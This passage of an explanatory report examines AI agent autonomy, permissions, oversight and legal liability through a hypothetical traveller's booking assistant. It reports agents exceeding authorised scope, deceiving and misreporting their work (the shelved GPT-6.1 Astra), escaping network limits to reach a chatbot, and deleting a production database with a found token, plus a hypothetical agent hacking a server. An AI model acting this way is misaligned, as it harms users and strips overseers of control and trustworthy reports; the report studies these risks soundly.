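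Another reply is to use pseudonyms, with a trusted intermediary keeping the record that links them to Ana's name. This works well for a single purchase, but someone who knew her could probably recognise her from a year of journeys.

The third reply is to delete records quickly. Removing an entry from a hash-linked log breaks the chain, so the company can keep each entry's contents outside the chain. It stores them with a long random number and puts only a hash of both in the chain. To delete the entry, it erases the contents and the random number. The remaining hash keeps the chain intact, and without the random number nobody can use it to test guesses about what Ana did.

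It is harder to decide how long to keep records before deleting them. If OpenAI had deleted its test records after 30 days, the evidence of the Medicare access would have been gone by 19 July, probably before anyone had looked for it. Keeping them for six months would have been enough in that case, but OpenAI is now reviewing tests as far back as November 2025. A company could compromise by erasing the contents of a record early and keeping its outline for longer. Ana could then still find out a year later which helper had opened her calendar, though not what it had read there.

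## Do these mechanisms let agents do more on their own, or less?

Most of the mechanisms described so far either restrict Ana's assistant or record what it does. They can also make her willing to let it work without watching it. Whether they make the assistant more autonomous depends partly on what "autonomous" means.

### Two meanings of autonomy

An agent's autonomy can mean its range, which is how many kinds of action it may take, or its independence, which is how long it works without a person. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) draws a similar distinction, but it calls range "agency" and keeps "autonomy" for independence. One of its examples is an agent that can only use a calculator but runs in the background unsupervised, so it has a narrow range and a lot of independence. Another agent has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback, so it has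 a wide range and little independence.

Feng and colleagues treat independence as a design choice. With the same model and the same tools, an agent can give its user any of five roles. For Ana's train, they might look like this:

| Ana's role | What happens |
|---|---|
| Operator | Ana plans and searches, and the assistant helps when she asks |
| Collaborator | They divide the work, and Ana can take over the assistant's part at any time |
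| Consultant | The assistant plans and searches, and asks Ana about her preferences |
| Approver | The assistant does the whole task but asks before it pays |
| Observer | The assistant books the train, and Ana can only watch or stop it |

*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) argues that organisations should consider what an agent is technically able to do when deciding how much autonomy to give it, but shouldn't base the decision on that alone. A company can require even a very capable agent to ask before every purchase.

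Narrower permissions can let an agent do more on its own. Suppose the assistant has full access to Ana's booking account and can cancel journeys or charge her card any amount. She would be unwise to leave it running overnight. If its token covers only one refundable ticket to Boston for up to $400, the worst it can do on the site is buy a ticket that she has to return. She can then let it watch the fares while she sleeps and buy if the price drops. Giving it access to her email might make it less independent, because she would want to read each message before it went out.

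### Longer runs within limits

Developers seem to reason the way Ana does, since most of those Salerno and colleagues surveyed were more willing to grant permissions in an isolated environment.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a post on Anthropic's site, reports that Claude Code works nine times as long between interruptions with automated review as it did under the previous default. The figure measures independence directly and covers all use of Claude Code, but Anthropic measured it and is using it to promote the feature. Some increase was inevitable because automated review replaces most of the prompts that used to interrupt the agent. The figure doesn't show whether the agent used the extra time well.

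The post's customer stories better illustrate how agents can work independently within limits. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers block the most dangerous commands outright, and automated review operates within those limits. One engineer, Kai Zhou, started an agent at 10 p.m. that worked until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. Garner Health has given Claude Code to all 550 of its employees, and its platform engineering manager says that having records of what people's agents do makes the company much more confident. Logs can therefore increase independence too, even though they don't block any actions. However, Anthropic chose these customers, and it is unlikely to have featured a company whose agent had caused serious damage.

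Identification could let an agent use services that would otherwise refuse it. If the assistant identifies the company behind it and shows the permissions Ana granted it, the booking site's operator knows whom to contact and which limits to enforce. But identification also makes an agent easier to block, so it helps only where the operator is willing to deal with agents.

### Tasks with unknown needs

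Least privilege works best when someone can list in advance what a task requires. Suppose Ana asks the assistant to "sort out Thursday". It starts with her train, discovers that a strike has cancelled it, and now needs to book a hotel for Wednesday night and tell her client. Nobody could have listed those permissions at the start. Ana could grant everything the assistant might need, but then it would have far more access than it needs on most days. If she grants access only for the train, it has to ask for more, and it can't get an answer while she is asleep.

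Some of Vorwerck's customers had this problem. At the payroll company Gusto, work that involved several code repositories used to stall while the agent waited for approval to open another folder. At Garner, staff compiled lists of approved commands by hand, but Claude Code still rejected chained commands. Automated review solved this by replacing a fixed list with a model's judgement. Part of the gain in independence therefore came from loosening a firm limit, so the ninefold figure is weak evidence that firm limits give agents more independence.

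A system like Progent can update an agent's permissions as the task develops and seldom needs a person's approval, but its tests used fairly well-defined tasks. Zhou's overnight agents also had an unusually clear goal, since they could use a score to check whether each change was an improvement. Ana's assistant has no such score for her Thursday, so it could do a lot of unwanted work before she woke up.

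### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that some agents should not exist at all. They sort systems into five levels by how much the model controls:

1. The model produces text that has no effect on what the program does next.
2. It chooses between paths that a developer has written.
3. It chooses a tool and the inputs for it.
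4. It decides which step comes next and when to stop.
5. It writes new code and runs it.

Ana's assistant is at level 4. Mitchell and colleagues reviewed research and product marketing, and compared the benefits and risks at these levels for 14 values. They found that higher levels bring more risk to privacy, safety and security. Both the benefits and the risks grow for efficiency and assistance.

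Mitchell and colleagues object to level 5 largely because developers would no longer control what code the agent can use. At the first four levels, developers can, for instance, prevent the agent from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code might get around such a barrier in a way nobody foresaw. Mitchell and colleagues see no clear benefit that would justify this risk and recommend semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control. They point to a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. People discovered the mistake by checking one warning system against another.

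The paper also discusses opponents who argue that fully autonomous systems could teach us about human intelligence or make up for human error. Others hope that artificial general intelligence, which some expect to be fully autonomous, could help with problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even over such a system. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) agrees, while *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) makes the weaker claim that full autonomy is premature, which would still allow it once agents become more reliable.

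Feng and colleagues partly answer this question by arguing that if independence is a design choice, developers can keep building more capable agents without making them fully autonomous. They propose "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body would state how an agent behaves so that other developers and agents know what to expect.

The paper's inconsistent definition of full autonomy is a bigger problem for its argument. The text defines it as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", but the table of levels mentions only the code. Claude Code writes and runs new code, so it belongs at level 5 in the table. But if it runs in a sandbox that it can't escape, it stays within its constraints and isn't fully autonomous by the definition in the text. The constraints seem to matter more than the code, and on that reading the paper mostly argues for limits that an agent can't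 change. The levels also don't account for the stakes. A model that only chooses between "approve" and "refuse" for mortgage applications is at level 2, yet it could do more damage than a coding agent sealed in a test environment.

The proposed alternative depends on effective human control. In a later position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that prolonged use of agents erodes the skills and attention that oversight requires. They apply a 1983 idea, the irony of automation, that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared she is when it fails. If they are right, a system described as semi-autonomous may in practice run almost unsupervised. Someone looking at her hundredth approval prompt often has nothing to check it against, unlike the people who caught the missile error, who could consult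 a second warning system.

To support overseers, they propose that developers add deliberate pauses at important moments, and that employers rotate the people who supervise agents and give them ways to keep up their own skills. These measures would make the agent somewhat less independent, but they would help ensure that a person can still step in.

### Safeguards that encourage too much delegation

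A visible safeguard might persuade people to hand over more than it can contain. Suppose a check stops 80% of an agent's harmful actions. If Ana then lets the agent take five times as many actions of the same kind, as many harmful ones get through as before. In general, the break-even point is

increase in actions = 1 ÷ (1 − share of harmful actions stopped)

Beyond the break-even point, total harm is higher than it was without the check, although Ana also gets more than five times as much done. She reaches that point sooner if she also hands over riskier tasks.

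There is some evidence that safeguards lead people to delegate more. Zhou now runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when he needs to. Garner's manager says employees no longer have to monitor their agents for hours, and an engineer at Gusto says that seeing automated review block actions at the right time gives his team the confidence to move quickly. Their confidence may be justified, but people can misjudge how well a safeguard protects them. In Yan's experiment, the people with standing rules felt in control even though they blocked the least overreach. Yan didn't test whether feeling in control would lead them to delegate more.

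Mitchell and colleagues also review many studies in which people accept an automated system's suggestions even when they are wrong, or become less vigilant as they use it. These studies make excessive delegation plausible, but they concern automation in general, so we can't use them to estimate how much a safeguard adds to these effects.

But the same customers don't trust automated review with everything. Chad Kunsman, who works on cloud systems at Gusto, turns it off and checks each call by hand when an agent is changing live infrastructure. Zhou reads the agent's comments on other people's code before they go out. Garner's manager has set automated review not to approve messages to other people. Kunsman also says that without automated review he would have wanted the speed of bypass mode, which has no checks. For users like him, automated review is an improvement even if it leads them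 to delegate a little more.

These are experienced engineers, and Anthropic picked them, so they may be more careful than most. A better test would be to give two groups of ordinary users the same safeguard, tell only one group about it, and compare the tasks each group hands over.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

How independently an agent can safely work depends on the controls around it and on its disposition, meaning how it tends to behave when nothing forces it to behave that way. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved a model largely because of its disposition.

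OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October, for complex tasks with less human help. Rai (2026), relaying a Wall Street Journal report in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, writes that the model tended to go beyond the tasks people had authorised without checking with them, was more deceptive than its predecessor, and sometimes misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation or for reporting its work to the user.

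Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had improved in another respect, as it was less prone to "model laziness", in which a model stops before it has finished a task. Jain described a trade-off between an agent that stays within its permitted scope and one that pushes through obstacles. For example, Ana wants her assistant to keep looking if the train has sold out. But an agent that tries to get past every obstacle may respond to a refused payment by trying her employer's card.

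External limits can stop some of this. Without a credential for the employer's card, the assistant can't charge it. But a permission system can't make an agent recognise that it should ask a question, or make its summary honest. Ana could check the summary against a log, if she has one, but then she loses much of the time the assistant was supposed to save her.

A persistent agent is also more likely to find any gap in its limits. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an example from that same month, involving an OpenAI research model other than GPT-6.1 Astra. An agent that was supposed to work offline got through a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later.

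Understanding its limits is also not enough to keep a model within them. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra in simulated cyberattacks, and Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway. Its reasons included that the action was harmless or not explicitly forbidden. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off during these tests, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation.

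OpenAI could have released the new model with tighter permissions, but it chose to keep working on the model's behaviour first. That seems sensible for a product that people would leave running unsupervised for long periods. External limits cap the harm an agent can do, but how often someone needs to check on it within those limits depends on how it tends to behave.

### When a site refuses the agent

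Even a well-behaved assistant with Ana's full permission can't book a train if the site blocks it. Amazon has been trying to keep out agents from Perplexity and Meta, and the disputes raise the question of whether a user's permission is enough or the site must also agree.

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser whose assistant can log in to a user's Amazon account and shop. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) says Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as a human user to get past technical barriers, while Perplexity saw the suit as an attempt to suppress a rival.

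In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney sided with Amazon and temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping agent, Comet, from its site. MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon* quotes her finding that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". On that view, Comet also needed Amazon's permission.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban on 4 August. It found that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers, because the user had. It didn't rule that a user's permission overrides the site's. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the finding depended heavily on how Comet's assistant works. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions for navigating the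 site. Only the user's computer communicates with Amazon. The court suggested that the result could be different for an agent with more autonomy, or one whose maker's servers contact the site directly.

This gives developers an incentive to run agents through the user's browser, even though that makes them harder to tell apart from the user. On a site that doesn't want agents, such an agent may be safer under this law than one that runs on its maker's servers.

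*Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) describes the ruling as deliberately narrow, and a footnote says that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. The court left its decision in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Amazon then changed its approach. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it filed an amended complaint on 21 September, which accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court and relies on contract law. At a hearing on 20 November, Perplexity asked the judge to dismiss that complaint. She indicated that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's employees, might be viable, according to *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026). In May,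 before the appeal ruling, she had set the trial for 27 September 2027 (Miller, 2026, *Amazon-Perplexity AI dispute over AI shopping agents gets trial date*).

Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, on 8 September. Amazon began blocking it on 20 September, without going to court, after Meta declined to exclude Amazon's store. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta says it keeps passwords in secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them. According to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta's AI shopper out of the digital mall*, Meta also says that Muse asks for confirmation before sensitive actions and that a second agent has to approve anything it sends online.

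The argument for the user is that she may shop on the site herself, so she should be free to choose a tool to help her. The Ninth Circuit was sympathetic, saying that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). In comments published with McCarthy's analysis, the law professor Eric Goldman worries that if sites add more contractual barriers, people could unknowingly break the rules unless they check that they have permission to visit each site.

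Amazon argues that an agent uses its servers and can cause trouble there. If Muse orders the wrong item, customers and sellers may complain to Amazon. The company compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It also says its own tool for shopping on other companies' sites identifies itself and lets brands opt out. Goldman accepts that sites need the power to refuse visitors so they can fend off attacks, but he expects them to claim more power than they need.

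Some of Amazon's objections have a technical answer. Its terms now require agents to identify themselves with a line of text in each request, which an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine compares to asking people to state their name at an unmonitored door. A signed request and a delegation token would prove who runs the agent and what its user has authorised, and the agent wouldn't need the customer's password. They would also make it easier to see why a site refuses an agent, because security would be a less convincing reason for Amazon to turn away one that had proved both.

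Money would still be a reason to keep agents out. In late November, Amazon and Meta were in talks about letting the Muse AI agent into Amazon's online store. UA.News' *Amazon and Meta discuss Muse AI agent's access to online store*, which relays a Fortune report, lists advertising and the display of search results among the main issues. Amazon earns $68.6 billion from advertising, and an agent could steer shoppers past the ads. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, says he doesn't rule out access for outside agents if there is a fair exchange of value.

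Meta has a lot to offer in such an exchange, since more than 10 million people had set up Muse by October. It already has partnerships with Walmart, Best Buy and Shopify. If sites admit agents through private deals like these, which sites Ana's assistant can use will depend on how well its maker can bargain, and a small company might not get its assistant into the booking site at all.

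## Who is legally answerable for what an agent does?

Suppose the booking site lets Ana's assistant in, and a $900 train ticket appears on her card statement. She can't sue the assistant, because current law generally treats an AI agent as software with no legal standing of its own. It can't own money, owe money or appear in court. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) applies this even to agents with their own digital wallets.

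A person or a company therefore has to bear the loss. It could be Ana, the company that runs the assistant, the developer of the model inside it, the booking site, or whoever set the permissions. US courts have barely begun to decide which. In Amazon's case against Perplexity, the Ninth Circuit noted that there was "little to no existing caselaw" on how to allocate responsibility for AI agents, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that the court did call Perplexity's assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", but only in deciding whether the anti-hacking law applied.

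An incident from April 2026 shows how many parties can be involved. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a coding agent working for PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent ran into a credential problem, found a token for the company's cloud provider in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the storage volume that held the production database. PocketOS ran the agent, Cursor built it, Anthropic made the model, and the cloud provider accepted the token. Each could probably name something another should have done differently.

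### Contracts made by software

Buying a ticket creates a contract, and US law has allowed software to make contracts since long before there were AI agents. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which 49 states have adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if nobody reviewed what they did or the terms they accepted. An official comment on the 1999 text was written on the assumption that programs follow preset instructions, but it leaves courts room to adapt if programs become able to act autonomously. India has a similar law, and a 2024 United Nations model law applies the same principle to automated contracts generally. So Ana can't avoid the $900 charge just because she never saw the order.

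South and colleagues point out that UETA may let a person undo a transaction if she made an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent and the system gave her no chance to correct it. She must report the error promptly and must not have benefited from the purchase. The rule would help someone who types 11 tickets when she wants one. It fits Ana's case less well because it covers an error "made by the individual", and her assistant made this one.

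She could also lose a good claim by using the ticket. A principal who accepts the benefits of an unauthorised deal may ratify it, which makes it binding after the fact. Infobae's *¿Quién pone las reglas del comercio agéntico?* (2026), an opinion piece, warns that a company could end up bound by clauses it never saw, thousands of times a day. That may overstate the danger, since ratification traditionally requires knowledge of the important facts. But if Ana sees the $900 charge on Tuesday and still takes the train on Thursday, she knows the price and may have ratified the purchase.

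### Actual and apparent authority

Agency law deals with people who act for others, such as a buyer who orders stock for a shop. The shop must honour any order the buyer had actual authority to place, meaning that she reasonably believed, from what the shop had told her, that it wanted the order. It must also honour orders within her apparent authority. She has this authority when the shop's own conduct leads a supplier to reasonably believe that she may place the order, even if the shop has privately forbidden it. As South and colleagues explain, this rule saves the supplier from investigating every buyer.

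If courts apply these rules to Ana's assistant, where she set her limit will matter a lot. A $400 limit typed into a chat restricts the assistant's actual authority, but the company running the booking site never sees it. The company sees a linked account and a working card, and may reasonably assume that Ana authorized a $900 order. If the assistant presents a token that contains the $400 limit, the company can hardly claim it believed Ana had allowed $900. South and colleagues therefore argue that verifiable delegation would make courts less dependent on appearances.

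The analogy with a human buyer is imperfect, because a human buyer agrees to the role and the shop can sue her if she exceeds her authority. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a language model can't consent to anything, so strictly speaking the doctrine doesn't apply. It still predicts that courts will hold an organisation to what its agent does, because the organisation configured the agent, gave it credentials and presented it to the public as acting on its behalf. Ana gave her assistant its credentials, but another company configured it, so this reasoning could make either of them answerable.

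Agency law could also discourage oversight. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) summarises an argument by the legal scholar Noam Kolt that a principal's liability for harm done by an agent depends on how much control the principal exercises, so an operator could avoid liability by not controlling its agent. Under that rule, a company that built careful limits and a stop button might be worse off in court than one that built neither. Kolt would instead divide liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the means to remedy it.

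A company whose software makes decisions for clients can also be their legal agent. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US federal judge ruled in 2024 that job applicants could sue Workday, which sells applicant-screening software, on the theory that it acted as an agent of the employers that used the software. In May 2025, the judge let an age-discrimination claim proceed as a collective action. The judge did not find in either decision that Workday had discriminated.

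### Negligence and the Air Canada chatbot

Under negligence law, a party must pay for harm it caused by carelessness. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* divides this into three questions: whether the party had a duty to be careful, whether it failed in that duty, and whether that failure caused the loss.

Ana is a customer of the company that runs her assistant, so that company probably owes her some care. It is harder to say whether a company owes any to strangers. The article takes an example from a discussion paper by lawyers and technologists convened by a Singapore government body. A user tells her assistant to sign her up for a class at midnight, but the server that holds her data is down for maintenance. The assistant hacks the server and leaks other people's personal information. The company that built the model may never have heard of the server's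 owner, and nobody told the assistant to hack anything.

Courts usually require only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable. Kolt questions whether even that test suits agents, whose behaviour is unpredictable and hard to observe. But each incident makes it harder to argue that such harm was unforeseeable. After the summer of 2026, a developer could hardly claim not to have foreseen that an agent might break into a server to finish a task.

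There is also no established standard for how careful a company has to be with agents, so a court might look at what competitors do. If most assistants enforced spending limits outside the model, a company that put the limit only in a prompt would look careless.

The best-known decision about a chatbot's mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's chatbot said that a passenger could travel first and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The chatbot also linked to a page stating that the fare could not be claimed after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, and the airline refused a partial refund.

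The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it and is harmed as a result. It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. The airline had argued, without saying why, that it couldn't be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal said this amounted to calling the chatbot a separate legal entity, a phrase that many accounts, including The Business Times', wrongly attribute to the airline.

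Records played a large part in the result. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. The airline relied on its contract terms but never produced them, so this defence failed. The airline also offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, and the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure. It awarded C$812.02, including interest and fees.

PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) says that courts, regulators and insurers are now making businesses pay for false information their chatbots make up. That may be the trend, but *Moffatt* is a small-claims decision that doesn't bind other courts. It also concerned false information that a company's own software gave a customer. The decision would help Ana more if her assistant had misled her than if it had only bought her a bad ticket.

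Contracts can shift the loss again. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one large AI provider's updated commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. A bill that two US senators announced on 1 October would expose both the builders of agents and the businesses that run them to civil and criminal liability if those agents hack other systems, but it wouldn't cover losses such as an overpriced train ticket.

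### Product liability

Under product liability, a person harmed by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud, but exempts free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer also remains liable for defects caused by updates under its control, which matters for an assistant that changes every few weeks.

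In any dispute with Ana, the company would have most of the evidence, and the Directive also addresses this problem. A claimant who presents enough facts to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets, but it can require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form. If the company refuses to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The court can also presume a defect that the claimant has shown to be likely if technical complexity makes her claim excessively difficult to prove.

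These rules would help Ana if she lived in Europe and her assistant had injured her or wiped her family photos. They wouldn't get her $900 back, because the Directive covers death, injury, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes, but not purely financial loss. PocketOS couldn't have used it either, because only individuals can claim.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but announced its withdrawal in February 2025, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes. For a financial loss, Ana would have to rely on her contract or national law.

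In the United States, it is less clear whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the design of the Character.AI chatbot app to proceed in a case about a teenager's death. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court reviewed that decision. US product liability law also generally excludes purely financial losses, so Ana would have the same problem there.

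### Oversight duties and named owners

The EU's AI Act contains duties of human oversight. These apply to systems it classes as high-risk, such as the hiring agent described earlier.

Article 14 covers how companies build such systems. The people who oversee one must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware that people tend to trust automated output too much. An approval prompt that nobody can understand would arguably not meet these requirements, even though it involves a person.

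Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the systems work, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A breach of either article can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

These duties start in December 2027 and August 2028, the same postponed dates as the record-keeping duties. Accounts written before the July amendment, such as *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026), still give August 2026. Ana doesn't have these duties when she books her own travel, because the Act doesn't apply them to personal use.

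Article 26 effectively requires someone at the organisation to be responsible for watching the system, but many companies couldn't say who that is. Kurtz and Krawiecka argue that most organisations don't know who is responsible when their AI systems cause harm. They also cite estimates that agents, service accounts and other machine identities outnumber human ones by more than 80 to 1 in large organisations.

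A common remedy is to give each agent a named human owner, who approves its permissions, answers questions about it and retires it. The owner's name has to stay current, because if she leaves and nobody replaces her, the agent may keep running with her old permissions. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a more extreme case, the orphan agent, whose deployer has died, dissolved or hidden its identity, so that anyone the agent harms has nobody to sue.

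An employee named as an agent's owner doesn't usually have to pay damages for harm it causes. If she is careless at work, her employer is normally liable to outsiders, and the AI Act puts its duties on the organisation. Naming her mainly lets an injured party or a regulator know whom to ask for an explanation.

### What a signed payment mandate proves

A payment mandate is a signed record of what a person has allowed an agent to buy. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is one example. The first version, from September 2025, used three kinds of mandate. For Ana's ticket, they might work like this:

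| Mandate | When the system uses it | What it would record |
|---|---|---|
| Cart | Ana is there to approve the purchase | The 2:05 p.m. train on Thursday, one seat, $360 |
| Intent | Ana won't be there | Any suitable train on Thursday for up to $400, until 6 p.m. today |
| Payment | The card network and bank need to assess the charge | That an agent took part, and whether Ana was there |

The seller signs the cart to confirm the offer. Ana then approves it on her phone, perhaps with her fingerprint, and the phone signs it with a secret key. If anyone changes $360 to $900 afterwards, her signature no longer matches. With an intent mandate, she signs the conditions in advance, and the seller or the bank can check the final order against those conditions.

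In a dispute, a valid signature is good evidence that Ana's key was used to sign exactly this content at a given time. It can also show that the seller offered the ticket at that price. Like a delegation token, it doesn't prove that she knew what she was signing.

A mandate is least helpful when the assistant has misread the request. Suppose Ana writes "get me to Boston for Thursday's meeting", which starts at 11 a.m., and the assistant turns this into "arrive in Boston on Thursday". In AP2's first version, the shopping agent writes the description of what the user wants and the user confirms it. If Ana signs without noticing the missing time and the assistant buys a ticket for an afternoon train, the purchase matches the mandate, and the signed mandate is evidence that she agreed to it. She would need her original message to show what she asked for, so a fair record should keep both the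 message and the mandate.

Other companies are working on similar tools. Biometric Update reports that Verifiable Intent also records instructions and approvals, and that a protocol called x401 lets a service request proof of who authorised an agent's actions.

### The Legal Context Protocol

A mandate records what Ana wanted to buy, but a purchase also has terms, such as whether she can get a refund and where she would have to bring a dispute. The Legal Context Protocol, launched in June 2026, deals with these terms. The American Arbitration Association, one of the protocol's two stewards, describes how it works in *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*. Before paying, the assistant fetches the seller's terms and checks them against the hash the seller quoted for the transaction. The payment record includes the hash, and each side keeps a copy of the terms. If the booking site later claims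 that the ticket was non-refundable, Ana can show which terms applied by matching the hash of her copy to the one in the payment record.

The association says the Legal Context Protocol doesn't make an agreement enforceable. It also doesn't block or slow a payment, so it wouldn't have stopped a $900 purchase. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* reports that the protocol halts expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them, but the association's account contradicts this.

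The hash is also optional, because the Legal Context Protocol specification requires only a link to the terms. A seller who provides only the link could change the document behind it after the sale, and Ana would have no hash to prove the change.

The protocol's documentation also states that "Proceeding constitutes consent", and compares this to the way people accept terms by using a website or clicking a button. Courts may not accept this argument. They often refuse to enforce website terms that a user had no reasonable notice of, and Infobae says no court has decided whether an agent consents to a page of terms by processing it.

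### When the bank treats a charge as authorised

Ana would probably think first of disputing the $900 with her bank. According to Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a law firm's alert, the law on disputes between users and banks is largely settled, mostly in the banks' favour. The law on disputes between users and the companies behind their agents is much less certain.

The main US rule for debit cards and bank transfers is Regulation E. Under its definition in the eCFR, the official online collection of federal regulations, a transfer isn't unauthorised if the consumer gave the person who made it the means of access to her account, unless she had told the bank that this person was no longer allowed to use it. SHAZAM's *Reg E and Unauthorized EFT Claims* gives the example of someone who borrows a card to buy an ingredient for dinner and adds a few things for themselves, a loss the cardholder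 bears. On this reading, if Ana gives the assistant her debit card number, she bears the loss when it overspends.

Delegation might change this. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* quotes the regulation's definition of an access device as a card, code or other means "that can be used by the consumer" to make transfers. A token that only the assistant can use, and only on the booking site, may not meet that definition. Ana could then argue that she never handed over access to her bank account. But the regulation also refers to a transfer by another "person", which an AI agent isn't, so it is hard to predict how a court would rule.

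A buyer has more protection when her agent pays by credit card. Under Regulation Z, a charge is authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. If they had none and she received no benefit from the charge, she is liable for at most $50. She can also dispute charges for goods or services that she didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. An article on Mondaq predicts that some buyers will file these disputes when they merely regret what their agent chose, and the seller usually bears the cost.

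In the three versions of Ana's case below, she pays by credit card and hasn't used the ticket.

### Version one: Ana set no limit

Ana asks her assistant for a train ticket to Boston on Thursday without naming a price, and it buys a $900 first-class ticket. The booking site has the stronger claim, because the order came from an assistant she had connected and nothing suggested a limit. A card dispute would probably fail, because the site is ready to provide exactly what the assistant ordered.

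Ana may have a stronger case against the assistant's company. Mondaq gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight with only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The booking meets every condition the user set, but the user could argue that a usable ticket was an implicit condition. Ana could argue that no sensible person would read her request as permission to spend $900 when the same train had seats for $250.

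The outcome depends on her request and the list of fares the assistant saw. She has a reasonable case if cheaper seats were available, but the company does if everything else had sold out before a holiday. The law is unsettled on whether a foolish choice within an open-ended request exceeds the agent's authority or is just poor service, for which the company's terms may offer no remedy.

### Version two: nobody enforced the limit

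Suppose Ana set a $400 limit only by typing it into the chat. The booking site never saw the limit, so its claim against her is about as strong as before. Her claim against the assistant's company is much stronger, because she gave a clear instruction and the assistant didn't follow it. That claim depends on the chat log and on anything the company told her about spending limits.

According to Mondaq, Visa requires companies that offer agent payments on its network to verify the user's instruction, enforce controls that match what the user delegated, and keep records. Ana can't enforce those rules herself, but they would help her show what a careful company does. The company might answer that its terms warn users about mistakes. A court would have to decide whether such a warning covers a limit that the company invited her to set.

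If the limit was in the token and the booking site charged $900 anyway, Ana has the stronger claim against the site. The token the site received shows that the assistant had no apparent authority to spend more than $400, which also helps her with the card issuer. Another part of UETA might help her too. If two parties agree on a procedure to detect errors and only one follows it, the one that did may be able to avoid the effect of an error that the procedure would have caught. South and colleagues suggest that verified delegation could serve as such a procedure.

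Courts haven't yet decided whether a limit in a token counts as notice to the seller. The seller's terms may also conflict with that limit. Target, for example, already treats an agent's choices as the customer's own, according to PYMNTS. If the booking site had a similar clause, a court would have to decide whether it overrides the token's $400 limit.

### Version three: Ana approved a misleading prompt

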